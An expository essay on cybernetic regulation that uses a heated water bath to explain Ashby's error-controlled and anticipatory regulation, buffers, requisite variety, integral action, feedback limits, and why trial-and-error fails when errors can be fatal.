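# Error-controlled and anticipatory regulation, and the problem of irreversible errors

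## What regulation is, and the two ways to do it

Regulation means keeping a quantity within acceptable limits while outside events keep pushing it out of them. A thermostat regulates the temperature of a room, an autopilot regulates the angle of an aircraft, and a mammal's body regulates the temperature of its blood. Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener named in 1948, treats these as cases of one process. A regulator can respond to a deviation after it has begun, or it can respond to the cause and prevent the deviation. This distinction and most of its vocabulary come from *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), by the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby.

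Ashby called the quantities that must stay within limits the essential variables, E, and the set of their acceptable states η (eta). A disturbance, D, is anything that could drive E out of η. Disturbances act through an environment, T, which includes everything the regulator must accept as given. Without regulation, the chain is D → T → E. The regulator, R, is whatever acts on T to keep E inside η. Ashby took η as settled in advance, as with a cat that has to keep dry or a fish that has to keep wet.

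Ashby's simplest example is a tank of water that a thermostat keeps between 36 and 37 °C. Someone may put a cold flask into the water. We can add to his example a living culture in the tank that dies if the water falls below 34 °C.

| Symbol | Name | In the water bath |
|---|---|---|
| D | disturbance | a cold flask, an open door, a patch of sunlight |
| T | environment | the tank, the water, and the way heat moves through them |
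| R | regulator | a thermostat with its heater, or a person at the heater's switch |
| E | essential variables | the water's temperature, and whether the culture is alive |
| η | acceptable states | 36 to 37 °C, with the culture alive |

### Waiting for the error, or acting on the cause

Suppose the tank holds nine litres at 37 °C and the flask holds one litre of water at 4 °C. If nothing intervened, the two would settle at 33.7 °C (ignoring heat exchanged with the room), and the culture would die.

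A thermostat does not respond when the flask goes in, because its only sensor is in the water and the water is still warm. The flask draws heat from the water, and the heater comes on only after the temperature falls below 36 °C. The heater must then supply heat faster than the flask draws it. If it reverses the fall at 35 °C, the culture is only chilled. If it is too weak, the water will still return to 37 °C eventually, but the culture will be dead by then.

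This is error-controlled regulation. The regulator detects the flask only through its effects, along the path D → T → E → R, and then acts back on the water. Engineers call this closed loop "feedback"; Ashby used the word more broadly, for any two parts that each affect the other. He also proved that no regulator of this kind can hold E perfectly constant, because if E never changed, the regulator would get no information about the disturbance. Bodies also regulate this way. People who move to high altitudes grow more red blood cells in response to the shortage of oxygen they experience after the move.

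Suppose the switch is worked by a person who sees the flask coming through the door. Warming a litre of water from 4 to 37 °C takes about 138 kilojoules, which a one-kilowatt heater supplies in a little over two minutes. If the person starts the heater as the flask goes in, and matches the heat supplied to the rate at which the flask absorbs it, the water around the flask need hardly cool. Information now goes directly from D to R. This is anticipatory regulation, as is a mouse's escape into its hole before the cat's claws reach it.

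Fourteen years later Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, called regulation that responds to the cause "cause-controlled" and illustrated it with a cow. The cow has an error-controlled reflex, in which a centre in the brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat when the blood cools. But if an experimenter drives ice-cold air past the cow, a thermometer in its brain shows the temperature rising without first falling, because nerves in the skin have already registered the cold. The error-controlled reflex stays in reserve. Conant and Ashby judged error control "primitive and demonstrably inferior", which is true if regulation is measured by how constant it can make the outcome, as they measured it, but that measure leaves out the resources needed to know the causes.

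Anticipation can be very demanding, because it needs early information about a disturbance and a way to tell which events will matter and how much (Heylighen and Joslyn, 2001, *Cybernetics and Second-Order Cybernetics*). The thermostat needs neither, since it deals with the flask, the door and the loss of afternoon sun in the same way, and nobody had to list them for it.

Feedforward is the best-known kind of anticipatory regulation, in which the regulator measures a disturbance and computes an action to cancel it. Anticipatory regulation also includes acting on a prediction without measuring the disturbance. For example, a technician might turn up the heater at nine every morning because the flasks usually come then, before seeing any flasks.

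### Buffers, and how much a regulator has to do

A third defence, buffering, needs no information. Heylighen and Joslyn describe it as the passive absorption of disturbances, and their examples are the wall of a heated room, the shock absorbers of a car, and a reservoir that evens out rainfall. Ashby contrasted the tortoise, protected by its shell, with the fencer, who wears no armour and has to watch every move of the other blade. For the bath, a buffer might be an insulating jacket against draughts, or more water. With 99 litres in the bath, adding the same flask brings the mixture to 36.7 °C, which is within the limits, without a sensor or heater.

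Some buffers are barriers, like the jacket. Others store energy or material that an active regulator can draw on when needed. In *A Cybernetic Musing In Praise of Buffers*, the cyberneticist Ranulph Glanville reports that he remembered buffers as a major part of his subject but found an "extraordinary lack of discussion" when he checked. He argues that they ought to be a major part. Buffers can only damp disturbances. Heylighen and Joslyn note that no wall, however thick, can by itself keep a room warmer than the average temperature outside.

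We can measure how much work a buffer saves using Ashby's concept of variety. Variety is the number of states an observer can distinguish in a thing, or the base-2 logarithm of that number, measured in bits. It depends on the observer as well as the thing. For example, a semaphore with two arms, each with eight possible positions, has 64 states when seen up close, but only 36 from a distance at which the observer can't tell which arm is which.

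Suppose that four disturbances would cool the bath by 1, 2, 3 and 4 degrees, and that the regulator has two settings, no heat or enough heat to add 2 degrees. Its best policy is to leave the two mild cases alone and heat in the two severe ones, which leaves the water either 1 or 2 degrees too cold. Four possibilities have become two, and with two settings no policy can do better. Ashby's law of requisite variety states this in general. In logarithms, and with a term K for whatever variety the buffers remove, Heylighen and Joslyn write it as

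V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K.

In the example, V(D) is 2 bits and V(R) is 1 bit, so without a buffer at least 1 bit is left over. If a jacket reduces the four disturbances to two, K is 1 bit and the remainder can fall to zero.

A range of actions is no use to a regulator that picks among them at random. A later version of the law, due to the systems theorist Arvid Aulin, makes this explicit. It replaces variety with entropy, H, which also takes account of how probable each state is:

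H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R) − K.

The new term, H(R|D), is the uncertainty that remains about the regulator's action once the disturbance is known. It is zero if the regulator always responds the same way to the same disturbance. If the regulator acts without regard to the disturbance, H(R|D) equals H(R), so the two terms cancel and only the buffers help. Lowering H(R|D) in a way that improves regulation requires knowledge of which action suits which disturbance.

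A regulator without that knowledge can still try one action after another until something works. This is called trial and error, a name Ashby thought about as misleading as it could be, because the important part is the success that ends the trials. He preferred "hunt and stick". A golfer looking for a lost ball uses this method, wandering until they find the ball and then stopping. It is error-controlled regulation with very little knowledge built in. Even a thermostat has more, because its maker has already wired it to turn on the heating when the water is cold. The method also requires that the regulator survive its failed attempts.

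### From fixed response to comprehension

Regulators that all work may have very different amounts of knowledge behind them, and it helps to separate three grades.

The lowest is a fixed response that happens to work. Heylighen and Joslyn imagine a simple water creature that can sense three conditions (too hot, too cold, just right) and do three things (swim up, swim down, stay put). That allows 27 possible sets of rules. Warm water lies on top, so the creature must swim down when too hot and up when too cold to survive, and only three of the 27 sets have it do both. Creatures with any of the other 24 eventually die. After enough generations, every survivor has a workable set of rules, but none understands why it works. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (2018), in *Comment to Clatterbuck*, calls this "competence without comprehension" and finds it everywhere in nature. At the water bath, a fixed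 response would be an instruction on the wall to run the heater for two minutes and twenty seconds whenever a flask goes in. This works very well for one-litre flasks from a 4 °C refrigerator.

Next comes a model that predicts. "Model" is a slippery word. Conant and Ashby started from a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral, went on to a relief of Switzerland with the mountains exaggerated and a subway map on which only the connections are right, and found no natural boundary at which things stop being models. They settled for a weak sense, in which a regulator is a model of a system if its actions correspond to the system's states through some fixed mapping. By that standard the instruction on the wall may qualify. Heylighen and Joslyn ask for more: the regulator must be able to work out what an action would lead to without performing it. Write w for the state of the world, P(w) for the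 regulator's representation of it, F for what the world does under a given action, and M for the model's prediction under the same action. The model is good if

M(P(w)) = P(F(w)),

that is, if predicting from what one perceives now gives the same result as waiting and perceiving what happens. A technician with a chart of past flasks, their volumes and temperatures and the cooling that followed, has such a model and can consult it before touching the switch.

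Dennett makes the same distinction using two types of creature, which he admits are caricatures. A Skinnerian creature (after the psychologist B. F. Skinner) tries things out and keeps doing what works. A Popperian creature (after the philosopher Karl Popper) first tests its options on an internal model. Some cases fall in between, such as rats that learn from a single bad experience to avoid whatever smelled that way. This looks like foresight, but an experimenter can easily fool the rats because their response depends entirely on the smell. Dennett calls it "a cheap substitute for a more comprehending model".

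Comprehension, the highest grade, is knowing why a system behaves as it does, well enough to predict what it would do under untried conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) reports a similar idea from several philosophers, who give the example of car mechanics. Mechanics who understand engines can make sense of an unfamiliar one and anticipate how a change in one part will affect the others. Other philosophers reply that ordinary knowledge already involves such abilities. A regulator needs this ability whether or not it is part of ordinary knowledge.

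The difference shows when someone brings the technician a kilogram of ice at 0 °C instead of water at 4 °C. The ice needs about 489 kilojoules of heat, because it has to melt before it can warm, and melting takes a lot of heat. The chart stops at 4 °C, and extending it by four degrees seems safe but gives only about 155 kilojoules. A technician who trusts the chart leaves the bath about eight degrees too cold and kills the culture. One who knows about melting gets it right the first time, even with no record of heating ice. Comprehension is also a matter of degree, since knowing only that heat flows from warm things to cold ones would not have been enough.

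It can be hard to tell from the outside whether a system that predicts well has grasped the mechanism behind what it predicts. In the old example of planetary motion, Johannes Kepler's ellipses predicted where the planets would be, and Isaac Newton later explained those ellipses with forces that also applied to much else. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, on simulated orbits until it predicted them accurately, even in solar systems that were not in its training data. They then briefly trained it further on a new task, to output the force on a planet. The forces were wrong, and they implied a nonsensical law of gravity that changed with the portion of the data used.

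That failure came from the network's design, not from transformers in general. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) gave a network of the same type continuous coordinates, instead of the thousands of separate position bins used by the earlier network, and added noise to its training examples. The network fitted ellipses when it could use a long stretch of the orbit, but came to represent Newtonian forces when they limited it to the immediate past. A long run of good predictions under familiar conditions is therefore weak evidence about which grade of knowledge produced them.

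None of this shows that a regulator should aim for the highest grade. Dennett thinks comprehension is "almost always optional, not necessary", and the thermostat supports his view unless someone brings in a flask so cold that the culture dies before the heater can restore the temperature. Knowledge of causes is hard to acquire and sometimes out of reach, while error control needs almost none. We still have to settle when it is enough to correct errors as they appear, and what a regulator must know beforehand when it is not.

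## Why a regulator that acts on errors must let some through

In the simplest case of regulation, a disturbance reaches the regulator, and the regulator turns it into a response before the two act together on the environment to produce an outcome. Ashby pointed out that this order assumes the regulator finishes its work before the environment starts to move. The mouse that reaches its hole ahead of the cat is fast enough, but the thermostat in the water bath is not.

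One remedy is to get the information to the regulator faster. Ashby's examples are nerve fibres that develop myelin sheaths and so carry signals faster, and traders who cable ahead about a perishable cargo so that the port can prepare before the ship arrives. Sometimes no faster route exists, and the regulator has to take its information from the outcome. Such a regulator can never be perfect. Ashby left out the formal proof, which takes only a few lines.

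### One reading, one response

Suppose the bath is at 36.5 °C and is exposed to one of three conditions: a draught that would cool it by a degree, still air, or sunlight that would warm it by a degree. The regulator can cool the water by a degree, do nothing, or heat it by a degree. Each cell shows the resulting deviation from 36.5 °C.

| | Cool | Do nothing | Heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draught | −2 | −1 | 0 |
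| Still air | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Sunlight | 0 | +1 | +2 |

A regulator that detects the condition directly can heat in the draught, do nothing in still air and cool in sunlight, keeping the deviation at 0 in all three. Suppose instead that the regulator detects only the deviation and follows a fixed rule with one response for each reading. It cannot keep the deviation at 0 in all three conditions, because it would have to respond to the same reading of 0 in three different ways.

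A rule also cannot bring even two of the conditions to the same outcome. No column of the table contains the same number twice, so under any single response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. If the draught and the sunlight ended in the same outcome, the regulator would have the same reading in both cases and respond in the same way, but then the outcomes would differ. The argument relies only on no column repeating a number, so it holds for any number of disturbances and responses. In symbols, T(d, r) is the outcome of disturbance d under response r, and f(e) is the response to reading e. An outcome e can persist under disturbance d only if e = T(d, f(e)). If e = T(d′, f(e)) as well, then d and d′ have the same entry in one column, so they are the same disturbance.

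Three disturbances therefore leave three outcomes, and the regulator has removed no variety. A designer can choose which disturbance ends at 0. For instance, a regulator that heats at 0, cools at −1 and does nothing at +1 holds the bath at 0 in a draught but leaves it a degree too cold in still air. The more sensible rule (heat when cold, cool when warm, otherwise do nothing) never settles in a draught. The heater comes on at −1 and brings the water to 0. It then goes off, the water falls back to −1, and the cycle repeats. Over the three conditions the readings still include −1, 0 and +1.

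Buffers are the exception, because they merge disturbances without any help from the regulator. If an outcome can appear up to k times in a column, then up to k disturbances can share it. Writing K for the logarithm of k, the limit becomes

V(E) ≥ V(D) − K.

Unlike the law of requisite variety, the limit has no term V(R) for the regulator's range of responses, so a wider range does not lower it.

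### Success cuts off the information

Ashby offered a simpler argument in place of the proof. He compared a good regulator to a skilled provider, whose family may live through difficult times without noticing anything unusual. But if the provider could learn of difficult times only by seeing the family go hungry, then the better they did the job, the less they would know about when to work harder.

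The more constant an error-controlled regulator makes E, the more it narrows the channel that supplies its information, so Ashby concluded that any success "can at best be partial".

Later work quantified how much information can help a regulator. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) reports that when a controller has measured a system's state, the entropy it can remove with a single action is at most what it could have removed without measuring, plus the information it has about the state. If a bath is equally likely to be at any of four temperatures, and a sensor reports only whether the temperature is one of the two higher or two lower ones, the sensor adds at most one bit to the entropy the controller can remove.

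Ashby's proof shows that error control removes no variety, but his argument from the channel allows it partial success, and thermostats, which work by error control, are useful. This tension arises because variety is the number of states a thing can take, regardless of how far apart they are.

Consider a heater whose output depends smoothly on the deviation, with three degrees' worth of heating for each degree of cold, and the same for cooling. If a steady disturbance would shift the bath by d degrees on its own, the bath settles at the deviation e where

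e = d − 3e, so e = d/4.

Steady disturbances of up to two degrees either way now shift the bath by at most half a degree, so the water stays between 36 and 37 °C and the culture is safe. The proof still holds because each disturbance leads to a different temperature. Anyone with a precise enough thermometer could multiply the deviation by four to recover the disturbance.

The judgement that error control is inferior depends partly on how success is measured. Conant and Ashby defined successful regulation as making the entropy of the outcomes as small as possible, partly because entropy also applies to outcomes that can be classified but not measured, such as the species of fish in a trawl. For a water bath, this measure can mislead. A bath that alternates between 20 and 60 °C has an entropy of one bit, and one that wanders evenly over eight temperatures between 36 and 37 °C has three bits,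 yet the culture survives only in the second. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that low entropy does not always mean small errors, though they treated this as a matter for mathematicians. *Some Comments on Cybernetics and Control* (Kickert, Bertrand and Praagman, 1978) pointed out practical conditions that restrict the use of both the entropy measure and the theorem about error control in control engineering.

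### Small errors against great ones

Ashby defended error control on the grounds that many real variables change by degrees, although he had until then divided the states of the essential variables sharply into "normal" and "lethal". A land animal passes through many degrees of dehydration before it dies of thirst, and a mechanism that turns it back halfway has saved its life, even though the animal suffers some discomfort. The regulator uses the information in small errors to prevent large ones. For Ashby this was enough to make error control the more important form. He called it "of the greatest importance and widest applicability" and gave it the rest of his book, though he judged it less favourably in his later work with Conant.

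Without the scale, the rescue fails. Suppose that in the table a deviation of 0 means life and any other deviation means death. As long as the culture is alive, the reading is 0, and the regulator gives its one response to 0. Its responses to −1 and +1, however good, come into use only when the culture is dead. If the response to 0 is to do nothing, the culture survives still air but dies in a draught or in sunlight. If the response is to heat, it survives only the draught. Whatever the rule, the culture survives one condition out of three, whereas a regulator that detected the condition directly would have saved it in all three.

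A scale also helps only if the regulator's sensor can measure it. If the culture becomes sluggish at 35 °C and dies below 34 °C, a thermometer gives useful warning, and a microscope that shows the culture's movements might too. An alarm that sounds when the culture stops breathing would give no useful warning, even though the harm is just as gradual.

The regulator's speed also matters. A commenter on the LessWrong post *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* notes that a thermostat's measurement typically lags its action by a minute or more, because heat takes time to spread. Suppose that new heat takes effect in the bath one minute after the water falls to 36 °C, which is two degrees above the temperature that kills the culture. The regulator can cope with a disturbance that cools the water by one degree a minute. A disturbance that cools it by three degrees a minute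 kills the culture before the heat arrives, even though the water passes through every intermediate temperature, so in that case a continuous scale is no more useful than a switch between normal and lethal.

### What memory changes

A more basic objection to Ashby's proof, from control engineers, is that real feedback does not happen in single moves. One of the sharpest critics was William Powers, a control engineer who developed perceptual control theory, an account of behaviour as the control of what an organism perceives. In *Underpinnings of PCT; Systems Theory and PCT*, Powers (1994) credits an earlier book of Ashby's with showing him how to apply feedback on a grand scale. But he stopped following Ashby's argument when Ashby began to treat behaviour as if it came in "little either-or packages", and he thought Ashby's drive for generality rested on a sketchy understanding of control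 systems.

The missing element is easy to see in the body's control of blood sugar. An article in The Psychologist explains that the glucose level and the error signal change each other at the same time, so the error signal brings itself to zero. According to the proof, this should be impossible if glucose is to end at the same level after a sugary meal as after a missed one.

Engineers usually reach zero error with integral action, in which the controller adds up its past errors and responds to the total as well as, or instead of, the current error. Suppose a steady draught would hold the bath one degree below its target of 36.5 °C. Once a minute the regulator reads the temperature, adds the shortfall to its total, and sets the heating to half of that total.

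| Minute | Heating in force (degrees) | Temperature (°C) | Total shortfall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 35.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 36.0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 36.25 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 36.375 | 1.875 |

The shortfall halves every minute, so the total approaches 2, and half of that is the one degree of heating that the draught requires. In sunlight the same process would end with one degree of cooling, and in still air with no heating or cooling. In all three cases the thermometer ends at 36.5 °C.

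This is a counterexample to the proof as it stands, because the proof assumed that a given reading always produces the same response. A regulator with memory can respond to a reading of 36.5 °C by heating in a draught and by cooling in sunlight. It also has the information it needs while the temperature is constant, at least as long as the draught stays the same, because it received that information through the channel earlier and stored it.

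But it got that information from the errors. If the temperature had never fallen, the total would have stayed at zero and there would have been no heating to offset the draught. Better tuning can shorten the episode. If the regulator sets the heating to the whole total instead of half, the bath is back at 36.5 °C after one minute and stays there. But the first reading is 35.5 °C under any setting.

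We can also restore Ashby's result by changing what counts as an outcome. Ashby allowed for this, since he was willing to treat a thirsty organism's whole path, ending in relief or death, as one unit. Conant and Ashby also noted that their formulation covers regulators with memory if the sets are defined suitably. Suppose the outcome is the complete record of temperatures from the first minute on. If the draught and the still air produced identical records, the regulator would have acted identically throughout, with or without memory. But under identical actions the draught and the still air produce different temperatures, so the records must differ somewhere. Error control can therefore give different disturbances the same final temperature but not the same complete record.

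### How much has to get through

The single-move table also leaves out any connection between one disturbance and the next. Conant (1969), in *The Information Transfer Required in Regulatory Processes*, treated disturbances as a sequence. By Conant and Ashby's account, he showed that error control conserves the information that flows from the disturbance to the outcome, so some variation must remain. A regulator that draws its information from the cause may in principle leave none. Conant described error-controlled regulators as "essentially coding devices" that take advantage of constraints, or regularities, in the sequence of inputs. For example, a draught at noon makes a draught a minute later more likely, so the error recorded at noon is still useful then. If each minute's weather were unrelated to the last, past errors would be useless to the regulator.

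In *Information-Theoretic Performance Limitations of Feedback Control*, Fang and Zhu (2019) turned this idea into an exact bound that includes memory and time. Let d be the disturbance at step k and z the feedback loop's total contribution at that step, so that the error is d + z. A response takes at least one step to travel round the loop, so z can depend only on earlier errors, which depend on earlier disturbances and the loop's initial state. Given that history, z is a fixed number (a regulator that makes random choices does no better). Adding a fixed number to d shifts the range of possible errors without narrowing it, so whatever was unpredictable about the disturbance is still unpredictable in the error.

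Fang and Zhu prove this for several ways of measuring the size of an error. For the most familiar, the root-mean-square error, the bound is

root-mean-square error ≥ 2^h / 4.13,

where h is the entropy of the present disturbance given all the previous ones, in bits, and 4.13 is the square root of 2πe. If the disturbances follow a normal distribution, the right-hand side is simply the standard deviation of the part that the past does not predict. For example, suppose the disturbances to the bath have a standard deviation of one degree and each depends on the past only through the one before it. With no correlation between successive minutes, no feedback controller can bring the typical error below one degree. With a correlation of 0.9 the floor falls to 0.44 degrees, and with 0.99 to 0.14 degrees.

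The bound holds for any controller whose output is a function of the past and for any distribution of disturbances, provided the loop's initial state is independent of the disturbances. Fang and Zhu were interested in controllers that use machine learning, and their result applies to a neural network as well as to a thermostat. A better learning method can bring the error closer to the bound but cannot lower the bound. *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2020) adds that when the controlled system is linear and unstable, so that deviations grow unless corrected, the bound also depends on the system's unstable poles, which describe how fast the deviations grow. A broomstick balanced upright on a moving hand is a familiar example of such a system.

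This bound also explains why integral action works. At the first step there are no past readings to use, so the bound depends on the full uncertainty about the disturbance. If the draught never changes, the first reading is enough to predict all later disturbances, and the bound is zero from the second step on. An integrator in effect makes a crude prediction that whatever has pushed the bath so far will keep pushing it. The prediction fails at the first step of each new draught, when there are no readings of that draught to use.

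Ashby's claim therefore needs narrowing. A regulator that acts on errors cannot avoid the first deviation caused by a disturbance that past errors gave no sign of, but it need not leave a permanent error. The only ways to avoid that first deviation are to make the environment absorb the disturbance or to get information from outside the loop, as the cow does through the nerves in its skin. Even then, perfect regulation is possible only in principle. The cow's brain grew warmer in the cold air, so the anticipatory response had overshot, and an animal with no error-controlled reflex in reserve would have had no way to detect the excess heat.

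The regulator cannot affect how much harm the first deviation does, which depends on the disturbance and the system that receives it. In the bath with integral action, a one-degree draught chills the culture for a minute. A three-degree draught lowers the water to 33.5 °C at the first reading and kills the culture. Even the best possible tuning only brings the water back to 36.5 °C a minute later, after the culture has died.

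## When trial and error is enough

A regulator that works by trial and error, which Ashby called "hunt and stick", needs even less built-in knowledge than a thermostat. It needs only a way to tell a good state from a bad one and a supply of different actions. It changes its action at random while the state is bad and keeps the same action once the state is good.

Ashby's plainest example is a sheet of flypaper in a room. Each fly wanders until it happens to land on the paper, and then it stays there. Ashby called a state an equilibrium if the system does not leave it on its own. For each fly the only such state is "on the paper", so the number of free flies falls towards zero, as though zero were the system's goal. He made the same point with a rat that cannot remember a maze because of brain damage. The rat will live as long as it stops when it comes across food.

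The length of any one search is unpredictable, but if each trial succeeds with probability s, a search takes 1/s trials on average. A fly with an even chance of landing on the paper at each move needs two moves on average, though it may need many more.

To make a regulator out of this, Ashby gave R an input with two values, good and bad. R keeps moving from state to state while the input is "bad" and stays where it is when the input is "good". The designer connects R to the environment so that the acceptable states η produce "good" and all others produce "bad". Two connected machines can come to rest only if each is at rest under the conditions that the other provides. Since R rests only on "good", the pair can settle only in an acceptable state. R needs no model of the environment and no information about the size or direction of the deviation.

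### A machine that changes its own wiring

Ashby built a machine on this principle, the homeostat, and described it in his earlier book *Design for a Brain* (1952). It has four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each unit sends the others a current that depends on the angle of its magnet, and the currents it receives turn that magnet. Depending on the settings of the connections, the magnets either return to the centre when pushed aside or swing outwards faster and faster. A stepping switch on each unit controls the settings. Each switch has 25 positions, so the four offer 390,625 combinations. Ashby took the values for the positions from a published table of random numbers. When a magnet swings about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closes and that unit's switch steps to a new position every two or three seconds until the magnet comes back.

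In one demonstration Ashby reversed a connection by hand, so that a current which had steadied the magnet now drove it away. The magnet ran off to one side, the switch stepped, and the first new setting happened to restore stability. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before a fourth worked. He also joined two magnets with a glass fibre, a complication he thought of only after building the machine. The homeostat found settings that were stable only with the fibre in place, so it became unstable again when he removed the fibre.

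Ashby compared the homeostat with an ordinary autopilot, which keeps an aeroplane level by moving the ailerons, the hinged surfaces on the wings. If a mechanic connects the ailerons in reverse, the autopilot will worsen every roll until the aeroplane crashes. A homeostat would worsen the roll only until the deviation was large enough to start its switches. Ashby reckoned that to stabilise an ordinary linear system of a thousand variables, a designer must set at least a thousand parameters correctly, whereas a system like the homeostat needs about six items of specification, including which variables are essential and how the threshold for a new trial relates to their limits. He concluded that such a pilot "could safely be joined to the ailerons at random", though this is safe only if the aeroplane has enough height to survive the wrong settings.

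### When a trial can be fatal

Ashby saw that a search might get stuck among bad states. He thought a designer could make this as unlikely as desired by giving R many states and letting it pass from any one to any other. That works if the search gets stuck because R has too few actions, but not if the environment has a state that no action can change, such as a crashed aeroplane or a dead culture. A trap is a state or set of states that the system cannot leave and from which it cannot reach the goal. The same state can be a trap relative to one goal and not another, as when flypaper holds a fly that the person in the room wants caught. Hunt and stick will settle in a trap as readily as in the goal, since it ends in whatever state it cannot leave.

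A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each trial succeeds with probability s, is fatal with probability q, and otherwise leaves the system as it was. Let P be the chance of ever succeeding. Either the first trial succeeds, or it fails harmlessly and the regulator is back where it started, with the same chance P as before. So

P = s + (1 − s − q)P, which gives P = s/(s + q).

The chance of succeeding by the nth trial is this figure multiplied by 1 − (1 − s − q)ⁿ. The results for s = 0.1 are as follows.

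| Chance that a trial is fatal (q) | Success within 10 trials | Success within 50 trials | Success ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Persistence is enough when no trial can be fatal. If each trial has a probability s of success and q of a fatal error, more trials raise the chance of eventual success toward s/(s + q) but never above it. Faster trials only bring the success or the fatal error sooner.

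Remembering past failures does not improve the chance of success either, if the regulator learns only not to repeat them. Suppose there are 100 settings, of which 10 work, 10 kill and 80 do nothing. A regulator that tries them in random order without repeats will finish sooner than one that forgets. But the first setting that has any effect is as likely to kill as to work, so the chance of success is still 0.5. To do better, the regulator would need to learn something from harmless failures about which untried settings are deadly. Learning theorists have studied when a learner can count on getting such information.

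### What trial and error requires

Trial and error is enough when the regulator can survive its errors, detect them in time and trace them to its actions, when each trial uses few resources, and when the situation repeats. Any of these conditions can fail while the others hold.

Survival depends on the environment as well as the regulator. *Design for a Brain* describes a homeostat whose movements can trip a relay, releasing a powerful spring that drags the magnets away from the centre. Nothing changes gradually as the magnets approach the tripping point, so nothing sets off a new trial before it is too late. Ashby thought that living things have the same weakness and that hunters exploit it. A stalking cat keeps the scene peaceful for its prey until the last moment, and people who poison vermin must make the first dose lethal.

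An error can be detected in time only if the threshold that triggers a new trial lies between the normal range and the lethal limit. Animals spit out strychnine because it tastes intensely bitter, but they have no defence against a poison without taste or smell. Ashby also cited a report of a seven-year-old girl who could not feel pain. Several times her mother had smelt burning flesh and found her leaning against the hot stove.

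For example, suppose the water bath's heater changes setting at random whenever the water is below 35 °C, and the culture dies at 34 °C. One setting in ten is right, and each wrong one lets the water fall by another 0.3 degrees before the next trial. The fourth wrong setting kills the culture, so the regulator has four trials, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. If each trial took a tenth of the time, the regulator would have 34 trials and the chance would rise to 97%. Speed helps here because the harm comes from time spent in a bad state, but it made no difference in the earlier calculation because the harm came from the trial itself.

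But a trial can also be too short. If new heat takes a minute to have any effect, a regulator that changes its setting every ten seconds will move off the right setting before the water responds. It may then keep a wrong setting because the water happened to recover during that trial. Hunt and stick requires that the result measured after an action be caused by that action, although it doesn't require any knowledge of why the action works. The same problem arises if somebody shuts a door during the search. The water warms up and the regulator keeps its current setting, but it is no better able to correct for the next draught.

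Each trial must take little time and do little harm, because a search may need very many of them. Ashby supposed that each setting has a one-in-ten chance of suiting any given environment, and that finding a setting to suit one environment takes a second on average. Finding a single setting that suits three environments then takes about a minute and a half, and finding one that suits twenty takes about 320 billion years. He wrote that "success at the millionth trial is equivalent to failure". If the regulator could instead use a separate, independent part for each of the twenty environments, the search would take about twenty seconds, even if the parts adapted one after another. Ashby concluded that a large brain must adapt in partly independent pieces. When a learner driver who can only just keep to the road changes gear, the car veers towards the pavement, but with practice the two skills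 stop interfering with each other.

An animal can also lose less to trial and error by trying its least disruptive responses first. *Design for a Brain* quotes the biologist Herbert Jennings on *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal that lives in a tube. When Jennings sent a cloud of carmine grains at it, it usually bent to one side, then briefly reversed the current of water that carried the grains. If that failed, it contracted into its tube, where it was safe but could not feed. It broke loose and swam away to build another tube only after repeated contractions. Blind variation alone would not produce this order, so *Stentor* has more knowledge built in than the homeostat, presumably by natural selection.

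Trial and error is safer when a problem recurs, because a regulator that remembers the answer has to risk the search only once. With s = 0.1 and q = 0.01, each search carries a 9% chance of death. A regulator that has to search for the answers to ten unrelated problems will survive them all with probability 0.39. If the same problem comes up ten times and the regulator remembers the answer, the probability is 0.91. The simple homeostat usually loses this advantage because adapting to a second environment overwrites the settings that suited the first, so it has to search again when it returns to the first.

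### When individuals die and the population learns

Evolution can work by trial and error even though most of its errors are fatal, because a population can adapt while many of its members die. The water creature described by Heylighen and Joslyn survives with only three of its 27 possible sets of rules, so a creature with randomly chosen rules has an 11% chance of surviving. Among fifty such creatures, about 44 will die, but there is a 99.7% chance that at least one has workable rules, and its descendants can refill the pond.

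The same applies to the calculation with s and q both at 0.1, where one system has an even chance of success. With ten independent copies, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.9%, though on average five are lost. This works only if the copies try different things, their deaths are independent, and survivors multiply or others can imitate them. Deaths are not independent if, for example, the pond dries up, because all fifty creatures then die whatever their rules for swimming.

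The economist Armen Alchian described markets in the same way in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago by roads they have picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. The travellers do not know which road that is, so those who picked it were lucky, even though they will look wise. An observer who does know can predict where people will still be travelling. If the stations move, some of the stranded travellers can set off again, and the pattern of traffic changes without anyone having changed route. Similarly, firms that make a profit survive in a market, whether they got there by reasoning or by luck.

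Alchian was much less hopeful about trial and error within a single firm. A firm can find its best policy this way only if it can compare the results of different actions and every step towards that policy is an improvement. He compared the firm to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of its own rock but might have to go down before it could reach the top of the mound. If conditions keep changing, the firm cannot compare results. Trial and error then "becomes survival or death", and the firm learns only whether its position is tolerable.

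That is too strong a claim for a firm with money in the bank, which can lose money for a year and then change course, much as a thirsty animal can turn back for water. It also sets a higher standard than Ashby's, which requires a regulator to reach only an acceptable state, not the best one. But Alchian was right to separate the market's success from the firm's. A market can find a profitable way of doing business through the bankruptcy of most of the firms that try other ways.

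The danger is also hard to judge from survivors. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A hundred-year-old business may likewise owe its age to luck, and we cannot tell without knowing how many businesses started.

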